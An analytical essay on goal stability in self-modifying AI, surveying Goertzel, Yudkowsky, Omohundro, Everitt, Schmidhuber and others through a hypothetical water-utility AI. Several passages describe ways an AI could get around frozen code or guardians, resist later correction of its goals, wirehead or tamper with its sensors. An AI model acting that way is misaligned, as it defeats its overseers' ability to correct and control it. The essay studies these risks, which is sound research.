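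An estimate that moves faster also follows people's mistakes more closely. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including the years of life each would gain, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each, spread over up to two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order to make them harder to recognise.

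On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The team then trained AI models to predict the choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent, depending on the type of model. For the least consistent group, predictions also tended to get worse as the training data aged.

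Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. An AI should adopt the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the participants' choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Their study shows how much inconsistency an AI would have to filter out to notice a change in settled moral views. It can't show how fast those views change, because it lasted days and used lay people's answers about imaginary patients.

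This is the best practical support for a limited pace. Suppose the water AI takes a noisy reading each month of what residents mean by "affordable". If it moves its estimate 10% of the way toward each reading, the random error in the estimate settles at about 23% of the error in a single reading. If it moves 50% of the way, the error settles at about 58%. But the slower AI lags about ten months behind a steady change in opinion, compared with two months for the faster one. Besbes and colleagues found the same tradeoff between remembering and forgetting in the bandit problem, but their gambler sees a payout after each choice, while the water AI gets no comparable feedback on what "affordable" should mean.

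### Goertzel's metagoals

Goertzel first rejects several ways of forcing an AI to keep its goals: making part of its code unchangeable, adding guardrails to its motivations, appointing a second AI as its guardian, or having several AIs watch one another. He expects none of these to work for AIs at or above human level. An AI with some frozen parts and many adaptable ones will often find ways to use the adaptable parts to get around the frozen ones. It can also ask or bribe people and other AIs to change what it can't, or negotiate with them. Guardians help only if their own motives are suitable. Human goals are also ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of anyone's goals probably wouldn't be coherent.

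He presents this as a strong feeling backed by reasons, not as a proof. The point about workarounds also assumes that the AI wants to escape the restriction, but the theorems on goal preservation describe agents that would choose to keep their goals.

His alternative is a metagoal, a goal about how to manage goals, which the AI pursues alongside its ordinary ones. The goal-stability metagoal directs the AI to make each change in its goals smaller than the one before:

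d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

G(t) stands for the AI's goals at time t, N is the length of a step, d measures the distance between two sets of goals, and c is a fixed number below 1. If c is 0.8 and the first change has size 1, the next must be smaller than 0.8 and the one after that smaller than 0.64.

Goertzel argues that this turns the AI's whole development into what mathematicians call a contraction. Let F be the rule that takes the AI's state at one time to its state some interval later. (Strictly, F acts on probability distributions over states, because chance plays a part.) F is a contraction if, for any two starting states x and y,

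d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y), with c below 1

Two different versions of the AI would then grow more alike with every step. If c is 0.8, at most 80% of the initial distance remains after one step, 64% after two, and about 11% after ten. The contraction mapping theorem guarantees that, in a space with no gaps, F leaves exactly one state unchanged and the AI approaches it from any starting point. Since events keep disturbing a real AI, Goertzel expects its goals to keep varying slightly around that state.

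Goertzel acknowledges that he only sketches his proofs, and the sketch has a gap, because shrinking steps along each path do not guarantee that different paths converge. For example, two AIs that never change their goals take steps of size zero, but if their goals differ, they stay equally far apart. If F is a contraction, another problem is that AIs starting with opposite goals end up with the same ones, so at least one loses its original goals. The metagoal makes goals stop changing, but not necessarily near where they started. With c at 0.8, a first change of 1 followed by shrinking changes in the same direction can add up to nearly 5.

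In more flexible versions, the AI may also revise the metagoal and the distance measure, as long as those revisions also get smaller over time. It uses the previous measure to judge each new one. Goertzel says the scheme could fail if the metagoal is too weak compared with the ordinary goals, rare upsets undo years of stability, the measure misses something important, or side effects of self-modification erode the metagoal.

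Moderated goal evolution is for an AI whose goals should keep changing. The simplest condition is a cap on each step:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k

where k is the most that the goals may change in one step. The AI must also try to keep its future states within a region that meets three mathematical conditions. The region must be compact, which roughly means that a finite list of template AIs would include one close to any state the AI might reach. Goertzel thinks hardware limits could ensure this over a given period. It must be convex, so that a blend of two workable states is also workable. And development must be continuous, so that small differences now lead to small differences later.

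Under these conditions, Schauder's theorem guarantees at least one distribution of states that F leaves unchanged. There may be more than one, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them. The AI would have to search, perhaps by simulating altered versions of itself before adopting any of them. Goertzel expects this to take a great deal of computing power. As a useful side effect, he expects that having to predict its own variants would give the AI a reason to stay simple enough to understand.

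Goertzel also gives a step-by-step version. The AI estimates how much its goals could plausibly have varied over a period, then adjusts so that the gap between that figure and a target is multiplied by a factor c at each step. If the target is 0.05 and the present figure is 0.25, the gap is 0.20. With c at 0.8, ten steps reduce the gap to about 0.02. Taken literally, the formula would also require an AI whose goals had varied less than the target to make them vary more. Goertzel elsewhere calls the target a limit, so he presumably doesn't intend this.

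Since no single metagoal suits every situation, he suggests a hybrid. While the AI is meeting its ordinary goals tolerably well, it lets them evolve at a moderate pace if it has good reason to think the conditions hold. If it can't establish that, because it lacks computing power or its surroundings are too unpredictable, it keeps its goals stable.

The hybrid has two exceptions. If the AI has been failing badly at its goals, it should lean toward changing them even when the conditions don't fully hold. If it sees no way to survive or grow under either metagoal, it may ignore both and modify itself more adventurously. A long drought could trigger the first exception for the water AI. If the AI couldn't supply water that was both safe and affordable, it would be allowed to redefine "safe" when residents most needed the old definition.

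### What a limit on each step leaves open

Suppose an AI's goals may change by at most 0.01 per step. After 1,000 steps of that size in the same direction, they will have moved by 10 without the AI ever breaking the rule. If each step went in a random direction, most of the movement would cancel out, and the typical distance would be only about 0.3. But the pressures on an agent's goals often push in one direction. If a slightly looser reading of "safe" saves money this month, a still looser one will probably save money next month. With a cap of 0.001, the same change would take 10,000 steps.

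Goertzel writes that small changes will not accumulate into large ones once the AI has settled down, but his theorems don't establish this. A distribution can stay the same while individual states change a great deal. Reshuffling a shuffled pack of cards, for example, moves nearly every card but leaves the order just as random. Elsewhere he accepts that a settled AI's ordinary goals may "evolve radically and unpredictably over time". Compactness puts some limit on how far the AI can move in total, but the compact region has to include everything the AI might plausibly become, and many of those possibilities could be unwelcome.

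Instead of limiting how fast an AI's goals change, a designer could cap how far they move from the originals. That would stop the drift, but an AI that reached the cap could go no further in that direction, however much conditions had changed. People could vote to raise the cap from time to time, though their own standards might have drifted along with the AI's.

A limited pace gives people time to react. If they reviewed the AI every 100 steps, with a cap of 0.01 per step, it could change by at most 1 between reviews. They would have to compare the AI with its original version as well as the previous one, or they could approve a long series of small changes whose total they would have rejected. They would also need a distance measure that tracks what they care about, because deleting "never" from "never cut a family off" is a tiny edit by most measures of text, though it reverses the rule.

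### A fixed aim with a revisable estimate

The rival answer is to keep the aim fixed and treat every statement of it as provisional. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) calls this external reference semantics. Under this approach, the top-level goals in the AI's code are hypotheses about something outside the AI, much as a rainfall forecast is a hypothesis about rain.

He starts with an AI that is certain of three goals, G1, G2 and G3, and whose programmers want to remove G3. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it refuses and only two if it agrees, so refusing is better by its present goals. An AI that is unsure whether G3 belongs on the list can instead treat the programmers' request as evidence that G3 was a mistake, and it has no more reason to protect a mistaken goal than a mistaken forecast.

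Yudkowsky illustrates the reasoning with 100,000 possible worlds. In 90,000 of them a planned action is "Friendly", meaning good for people, and in 10,000 it is not. The programmers object in 9 of the 90,000 worlds where the action is Friendly. Suppose they would also object in half of the 10,000 where it is not. An objection then lowers the probability that the action is Friendly from the AI's initial estimate of 90% to about 1 in 560.

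Under this scheme, the water AI could keep the aim of providing water that residents would, on reflection, consider affordable. It could switch from keeping average bills low to banning disconnections because it had learned more about what residents would endorse. If the evidence was good enough, it could make that change all at once, which a cap on each step would forbid. It would have no reason to make even a tiny change within the cap unless it had evidence for it.

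The AI still needs a definite target for its hypotheses. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends the idea to moral growth. He notes that racial segregation on American buses was within living memory, and suspects that some practice people now accept will look as bad to their descendants. An AI with today's values built in could preserve that practice, while one that extrapolated people's wishes would try to foresee the objection to it.

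He names three reasons for caution about an extrapolated wish: it may be unpredictable, it may contradict itself, or it may be so far from people's present views that they couldn't understand it. The more a wish has these problems, the less the AI should act on it, though the standard for preventing something should be lower than for bringing it about. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. This also limits change, but according to how well supported a change is rather than how large it is.

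The scheme can fail when the AI collects its evidence. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that, without great care in the design, the supposed goals would become mere proxies for whatever signals can adjust them. A water AI that learned the meaning of "affordable" from council votes might start pursuing the votes, which it could influence by lowering prices before an election. The assistants in the DeepMind model can distort their evidence even without such a motive, because their ordinary influence shifts the values they are estimating.

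Even undistorted evidence may not be enough. Forecasters can eventually check a rainfall forecast against the actual rainfall, but nobody will ever observe what people would want if they were wiser. There may also be no single answer to find, an objection Spizzirri raises against a related proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In that proposal, an AI assumes that people have a utility function but is uncertain what it is. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure, so there would be no correct ranking to estimate. Coherent extrapolated volition avoids part of this problem by acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but those wishes may not agree on much.

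Programmers must also write the first procedure for extrapolating wishes. Yudkowsky intended that procedure to be able to rewrite or replace itself, so that the programmers' early mistakes would not be permanent. But he recognised that different starting definitions might lead to different final procedures, each consistent by its own standards. In that case the programmers' first choice would still determine the outcome, and an AI that used its final procedure to check the result would find nothing wrong.

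## The argument that an agent can improve itself and keep its goals

Goertzel proposes metagoals on the assumption that a self-modifying AI needs an added rule to manage changes in its goals. Others argue that a competent agent needs no such rule. It would rewrite its methods whenever that helped, but it would leave its goals alone because changing them would be a mistake when judged by its current goals. If they are right, nobody has to choose between an agent that becomes outdated and one whose goals drift.

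### Judging each change by present goals

The best-known version of the argument is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented at a conference in 2008. He uses "drives" to mean tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its design counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his lecture, summarizes the reasoning.

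An AI chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goals best. Rewriting its own software is an unusually important action because it affects everything the AI does afterwards. If the water AI finds a way to plan its pumping in half the time, it benefits every day from then on. But it decides on a rewrite beforehand, so it judges the result by its present goals. By that standard, it would do worse if the same rewrite also slightly loosened what it counts as safe water. It will nearly always reject a new goal for the same reason, since an AI that pursues something else will achieve less of its present goals.

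Omohundro's example is an AI that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests that it change itself to enjoy burning them. The AI would be pleased with every fire after the change, but it has to decide whether to agree while it still loves books.

Omohundro also concludes that the AI would study itself closely before changing anything. It would spell out its goals, even if its designers had left them implicit in the code, because its future versions will modify themselves too and can only serve the present goals if they know what those are. Stopping such an AI from improving itself would be very hard. If the designers barred it from editing its own code, it could build a second AI to do the forbidden computation, or run new code in a layer on top of the old. Goertzel expects an AI to get around frozen goals in much the same way. In Omohundro's view, however, the AI has a reason to get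 around limits on its abilities but usually has none to get around the protection of its goals.

### Whether there is a fixed goal to protect

Critics question the assumption that an advanced AI will have fixed goals. Developers train today's systems on examples and rewards rather than writing a utility function into them, and the resulting system may have habits that conflict. It would then have no single standard for accepting or rejecting a change to its own code. Some AI builders doubt that any working system will ever be organised around a utility function.

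*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* limits its argument to a possible future kind of AI whose utility function assigns values to states of the world. It excludes the reinforcement learners of its day, which seek only reward and may seize control of their own reward signal.

Omohundro replies that an AI with inconsistent goals will make them consistent. Someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel and never ending up better off. Anyone who noticed could also make money by charging them for each leg. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that a competitor is already exploiting, but an AI that can inspect its own code could look for all of them. Once it had removed them, it would behave as if it had a utility function and would have a reason to protect that function.

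This reply is incomplete because the AI has to give up a preference to break a circle of preferences, and the preferences themselves do not determine which one. Suppose training has left the water AI preferring low bills to full reservoirs, full reservoirs to a ban on disconnections, and a ban on disconnections to low bills. Its policy on families in debt would depend on which preference it dropped. Making its preferences consistent could therefore change its values more than anything it did later, and this would happen before the AI had a settled goal to preserve.

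Fitting a utility function is also a weak requirement. Everitt and colleagues point out that, where self-modification is impossible, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes. By this standard, even a broken pump controller behaves optimally. Omohundro's argument makes the stronger assumption that the agent plans for particular outcomes in the world and can foresee how a rewrite would affect them. The argument is convincing for such an agent, but it does not show that training will produce one.

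### Three ways to value a change of goals

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three types of agent. The types differ in how they value the choice of their next policy or utility function:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its present policy would always choose them.
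- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and correctly predicts that a modified version of itself will act differently.

Suppose the water AI's utility on any day lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it keeps its goal, it gets a utility of 0.8 a day, for a discounted total of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. It then discovers that it can replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to everything. With that goal, it would have no reason to run the waterworks well, so suppose that from the next day the service has a utility of only 0.2 a day under the original function.

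| Type of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 2.6 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score every day, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The ignorant agent sees no difference, because it assumes that it will keep running the waterworks as before. The realistic agent counts 0.8 for today and 0.2 for each later day, for a total of 2.6.

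Everitt and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always satisfied is an optimal choice, whatever its original goal was. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, and could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent places the same value on every self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. Either agent can do arbitrarily badly as judged by its original goal.

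The theorem about realistic agents is the one that supports Omohundro. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the current version still acts optimally and is considering a successor that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the successor's expected value. The agent could avoid the loss by keeping its original policy, so it never chooses that successor. The same reasoning then applies to the next version.

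*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition. Their realistic agent may make any number of changes it considers neutral, such as rewriting its code to run faster, and none of them will make it act worse.

The theorem is limited as a guide to choosing between fixed and changing agents because it assumes an agent that is optimal from the start and so has no bad methods to replace. It shows that an agent with nothing to learn about choosing well would keep its goals, but it doesn't show that a flawed agent can improve itself and keep them.

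The argument also requires the agent to know what each action would do to its own program. It covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. A water AI that scored itself on reported lead levels could keep its goal intact and tamper with the lead sensor. Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess robot. If its goal is to maximize its internal count of wins, it can raise the count directly. He thinks designers can avoid this by defining the goal as winning real games.

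### What goal preservation costs

The changes a realistic agent makes to itself are harmless as judged by its original utility function, but that function may not capture what its designers want. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers specified the goal wrongly and later tried to correct it, the agent would resist. The water AI, for example, would try to stop the later council from redefining "affordable".

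Teaching the agent its values gradually can cause the same problem. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that an agent cannot start with no values, since it would then have no motive to learn any, and that most values would lead it to prevent further updates. An agent that learns its values while doing its job has many chances to influence what it learns. Yudkowsky's scheme is meant to avoid this by having the AI revise an estimate of what people want while its aim stays the same.

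Goal preservation can also make an agent slower to notice that the world has changed. An agent may have code that requires it to occasionally try options that look worse. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may remove this code, because such trials usually lower expected utility by the agent's present beliefs. A water AI that stopped testing the wells for this reason would keep its goal but gain one of the main weaknesses of a fixed agent.

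### When rivals can see an agent's goals

Omohundro allows a few exceptions to his argument. Two are minor. An AI might want its own stored utility function to read zero, or might be so short of memory that it deletes the parts of its utility function it never expects to use. The more serious exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, comes from conflict with other agents. An agent may benefit from giving itself a desire to retaliate, even when doing so harms it, and then letting its rivals see this desire.

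Suppose a gang can disable the city's pumps and demands $2 million not to. An outage would cost $10 million, so the water AI pays, and other gangs learn of it. If the AI gave itself an overriding aversion to paying ransoms and proved to everyone that the change was real, most gangs would have no reason to threaten it. If it would otherwise face one such demand a year, the new goal is worth adopting when the yearly chance of an attack falls below 20%, because the expected loss from outages is then less than the $2 million ransom.

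The theorem on realistic agents does not rule this out, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what happens to the agent does not depend on how it has modified itself. A rival that inspects the agent's goals before deciding whether to attack breaks that assumption.

Defenders of goal preservation can reply that the agent was still acting on its old goals when it chose to change them. The agent intended and endorsed the change beforehand, so it does not count as value drift. This reply is consistent with Omohundro's claim about how an agent decides, but it no longer supports his conclusion that the agent's goals will stay the same.

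A more practical reply is that an agent can often limit its actions without changing its goals. The city could remove the AI's access to the bank account, so that it could not pay a ransom even if it wanted to. That would not help if the gang demanded something the AI must control to do its job, such as the valves. Changing the AI's goals might then be the only convincing commitment.

The new goal would also outlast the threat. An AI with a fixed aversion to paying under pressure might refuse to pay an overdue bill when a chlorine supplier threatened to stop deliveries. Before adopting the new goal, the AI could hide a way to restore its old one, but a gang that suspected this would no longer be deterred. How much the exception matters therefore depends on how often agents face such threats and how well their rivals can read their code.

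### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with poor methods and has to find better ones, a case that the theorem on realistic agents leaves out. The program, called a Gödel machine, has two parts. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its utility function, the computing resources each operation uses and whatever its designers know about the environment.

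The search produces possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. The machine may carry out a rewrite only when it has proved that

u(switch now) > u(do not switch now)

where u is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. If it does not switch, it goes on running its present program, which includes the search for other rewrites.

The inequality compares the risk of making one specific change at one specific time with the risk of staying the same. The left side includes everything that follows from the change, such as any later rewrites the new program would make, and the right side includes the benefits of waiting. Because the machine can decline one rewrite and accept another tomorrow, it never has to choose between changing and staying the same forever.

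For example, suppose the water AI produces 10 units of value a day and has 1,000 days left to run. It finds a rewrite that would raise output to 12 units a day but would delete the proof searcher to free up computing power. If it keeps searching, it can expect to find a rewrite in 100 days that would raise output to 15. Switching now would bring 12,000 units. Waiting would bring 1,000 in the first 100 days and 13,500 in the remaining 900, or 14,500 in all, so the AI should wait. With only 150 days left, switching would bring 1,800 and waiting 1,750, so it should switch. If the first rewrite left the searcher intact, the AI could adopt it at once and still find the better one later.

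Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected value than waiting for any alternative its search would have produced. The machine does not have to calculate either value, as long as it can prove which is larger. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change. The machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is better according to the old function. It therefore cannot adopt a function that assigns it imaginary rewards.

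The guarantee depends on the axioms being true as well as consistent. If one axiom is that rainfall will stay within its historical range, and it doesn't, the machine could prove that a rewrite is useful and still be wrong. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by letting the axioms list many possible environments, or specify only that the environment follows some computable pattern. But the weaker these assumptions are, the less the machine can prove about what will work.

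The machine also has to ignore every change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, because if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. But people often adopt useful changes without proof. Retraining the malware classifiers helped, for example, although nobody had proved that it would. If the search finds nothing, a Gödel machine keeps its original program indefinitely and runs all the risks of a fixed agent. Schmidhuber also gives a looser rule, which lets the machine accept any rewrite that it can prove is no worse than waiting, but the rule still treats an unproved change as riskier than no change.

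Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" let a program modify itself without any proof and, from time to time, undo the modifications that had not been followed by a faster rate of reward. A program can then benefit from changes that nobody could justify in advance, provided that the harm from a bad one is visible and reversible. More recently, Wang, Piękos and colleagues also relied on tests in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which approximates the ideal machine with programs that edit their own code. They found that an agent's score on programming tasks does not match its potential for further self-improvement, so a test of present ability cannot simply replace the left side of Schmidhuber's inequality.

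### Why an agent has trouble trusting its successor

Even with true axioms and unlimited time, an agent that relies on proofs runs into a logical problem when it considers a successor that will also act only on what it can prove. The agent can't check the successor's future decisions one at a time, because it doesn't know what the successor will observe or prove. It needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be good because the successor will act only on statements it has proved, and everything it proves is true. The problem is showing that everything the successor proves is true.

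Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) analyzed it for an agent that closely resembles a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests alternatives, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if it finds an error.

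Let T be the agent's set of axioms and T′ its successor's. To approve the successor by the general argument, the agent must be able to prove, for every relevant statement φ,

if T′ proves φ, then φ is true

If the successor keeps the same axioms, which is the natural choice, then T′ is T. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that if a system like T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then it can prove φ. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement φ could therefore prove that 0 = 1. An agent using such a system could also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, and so could justify anything. If an agent's axioms are consistent, it cannot give a successor with equally strong axioms the general trust that the argument requires.

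Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of too much trust with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

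An agent that uses only the standard axioms of mathematics cannot trust its next self in this way, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle that blocks useful rewrites therefore also protects the agent from the paradox. When the agent in this example waits, it leaves its program unchanged and relies on that program running again at the next step. So leaving a program unchanged doesn't solve the problem of trust, because an agent that must justify its choices by proof must also justify relying on its unchanged future self.

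Researchers call an agent that can approve successors similar to itself a tiling agent. Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. The simpler one uses a series of axiom systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where an agent can use each system to justify trusting the one below it. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify any more by this method. Starting with a higher system would allow more rewrites, but each successor would still have weaker axioms than its predecessor.

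The other solution uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which justifies trusting the next one up, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. This trust covers only statements that something holds at every moment, where a computer could check any given moment. One example is "The AI has not destroyed the world by time t", for all t. The trust doesn't extend to the statement that the button will eventually be pressed, because no check at any moment could show it to be false.

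Fallenstein and Soares show that this limited trust can still work for an agent with a discounted utility function. The agent can add up its utility to a finite time and put a limit on the rest. If γ is 0.9, everything after the first 50 days makes up only about 0.5% of the largest possible total. The agent can therefore compare two plans using statements that each concern a finite period.

Fallenstein and Soares admit that it is unrealistic for their agents to reason about the outside world by formal logic. But they expect similar difficulties in other designs, and point out that one attempt to replace proofs with probabilities led to almost the same procrastination paradox. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, introduced a follow-up paper on "Vingean reflection", the broader problem of how an agent can reason reliably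 about future versions of itself. An agent cannot predict exactly what more intelligent versions of itself will do, so it needs some general reason to trust them.

Designers can avoid part of the difficulty by relying on their own confidence that a set of axioms is true, even though the axioms cannot prove it. They could install a proof checker that uses these axioms and that the agent may not alter. The agent would then have to prove only that each new method is at least as good as the one it replaces, not that the checker's later decisions will be sound. It could change its methods any number of times, but the checker would still be built on what its designers knew at the start, and the agent could not adopt any method whose merits the checker could not express.

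## The argument that repeated self-modification corrupts values

Most agents that could rewrite themselves would not have a proof checker of this kind. They would judge their changes by tests and estimates, and would sometimes be wrong. On one view, these mistakes accumulate, so an agent that changes itself often enough will almost certainly lose its original values.

### Drift followed by freezing

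Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, contains an early version of the argument. He lists his positions there without justifying them. In what he regards as the default case, researchers with only a shallow understanding build an AI that becomes able to improve itself. Its early changes are haphazard. They make it more capable on balance, but some may also shift its values. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, which then "freeze (forever)".

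If this is right, the tendency Omohundro described adds to the problem, because an AI that protects its current goals will protect whatever goals it has when it becomes good at protecting them. Suppose the water AI spends its first year replacing slow routines with faster ones. One replacement estimates lead levels from cheap sensors that miss short spikes. A later one simplifies the definition of safe water to cover only what those sensors can detect. If the AI then learns to prove that its rewrites preserve its goal, it will preserve the simplified definition and have a reason to resist a council that tries to restore the original.

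Yudkowsky expected the AI's rise to be fast, but thought the argument would still hold if it took two years. He wanted designers to build an AI that never makes a change that might alter its values, and to guarantee that this would remain true through a billion changes in a row.

### How small risks accumulate

A little arithmetic shows why he set such a strict standard. Suppose each change has a probability p of corrupting the agent's values, so it leaves them intact with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all of n changes leave the values intact with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one corruption is therefore

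1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, a million changes give a 63% chance of at least one corruption. A water AI that edited itself once a second would make that many changes in less than twelve days. To keep the total risk from a billion changes to 1%, p would have to be about 10^−11, or one in 100 billion. Testing could hardly establish this, because designers would need about 300 billion trial changes without a corruption to be 95% confident that p was that low.

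The result depends heavily on how often the agent modifies itself. A water AI that edited itself once a day would make about 18,000 changes in fifty years, and with the same p its total risk would be only 1.8%. In Yudkowsky's account, the changes that matter are those the AI makes before it can check them properly. If there are 1,000 of these and each has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting its values, there is a 9.5% chance that the AI will go on to protect corrupted values.

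The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. It also counts every corruption equally, whether it is disastrous or only slightly changes how the AI rounds household bills. And it doesn't explain why an agent that judges each change by its current goals would make these errors.

### Which errors grow

Tětek and colleagues supply part of the explanation. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues, that a realistic agent's later versions will serve its original goal as well as the first did, covers only agents that always choose the best action. Tětek and colleagues put exact definitions on the four defects mentioned earlier, the first three with errors no larger than some number ε:

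- An agent with errors of choice picks actions whose expected value, including their later effects, is up to ε below that of the best action.
- A misaligned agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An ignorant agent's probabilities for its next observation are wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

They let each agent modify itself freely. At step t, they compared the value it could expect from then on with the value its original version could expect in the same situation. For an agent with errors of choice, the average loss can be as large as

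min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor and utility at each step lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the version running at step t will lose an amount δ from then on. The first version discounts that loss to γ^(t−1)δ. The total loss from its errors, discounted the same way, is at most ε, so γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The other term, 1/(1 − γ), is the most any agent could gain and therefore the most it could lose.

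With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and doubles about every 69 steps. It reaches 1 near step 459 and its maximum of 100 near step 917, by which point the agent may be achieving nothing of value under its original goal.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. In the water case, the agent would be a series of AIs, each of which runs the city for a day and then installs the next. The first 917 do the job perfectly, and all the later ones shut down the pumps. Evaluated on day 1, the shutdown counts as a loss of just under 0.01 because it is so far in the future, but evaluated on day 918 it is a total loss.

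Designers who valued the future exactly as the discount factor implies would think they had lost almost nothing. But designers may discount only to make the calculation manageable, and the people who need water on day 918 will care about it as much as anyone did on day 1. Heavier discounting allows a faster decline. With γ at 0.9, the loss could reach its ceiling, now 10, near step 67.

The comparison with a fixed agent depends on Tětek and colleagues' assumption that an unmodified agent's choices stay within ε of the best in every situation. Without that assumption, a fixed program could also contain an instruction to shut down the pumps after 917 days. The assumption is reasonable for a program that applies the same sound procedure every day. A modified agent uses a procedure that an earlier, error-prone version chose for it, so one bad choice can affect all the later ones.

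Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, every version judges its successor by that same function, and later versions serve it as well as the first did. If the function is off by up to 0.01 per step, the agent can misjudge the value of a whole plan by up to 1. It might underrate the best plan by 1 and overrate a worse one by 1, so it could lose up to 2 by choosing the worse plan.

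| Imperfection, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 | Limit on loss at step 1 | Near step 459 | Near step 917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of choice | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Wrong utility function | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The last row shows that a constant error can still be large. Suppose a single accident would permanently ruin the city's aquifer, and the water AI believes that each of two treatment methods carries a 1% daily risk of such an accident. In fact, one method carries no risk and the other carries a 2% risk. The AI's beliefs are off by only one percentage point, but if it picks the risky method, its expected loss is about two-thirds of the value it could have achieved.

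Impatience can be as harmful. An AI with a daily discount factor of 0.99 gives the next 69 days about as much weight as all later days combined. It could therefore choose 69 days of good service followed by permanent failure over 69 days of failure followed by permanent good service. If the right factor is 0.999, the later days are worth fourteen times as much as the first 69.

A fixed agent with the same wrong beliefs, values or discount factor could lose just as much. This model therefore gives no reason to forbid self-modification if the main fear is that an AI's forecasts or goals are slightly wrong. The argument that self-modification causes values to drift depends on the agent making mistakes when it chooses what to do.

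The result for those errors is a worst case in which the agent can change any part of itself at any step and no human ever corrects it, with no estimate of how likely that is. When Tětek and colleagues made the errors in the utility function random, the average loss was still at least a quarter of the worst case. They didn't calculate an average for errors of choice, though they suspect that many realistic models would show a similar pattern over long periods. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

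### When improvement undermines learning

People can correct an agent only if it can still learn from them. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility–learning tension", in which a change an agent makes to itself can improve its performance on the evidence it already has and also make it less able to learn reliably from new evidence.

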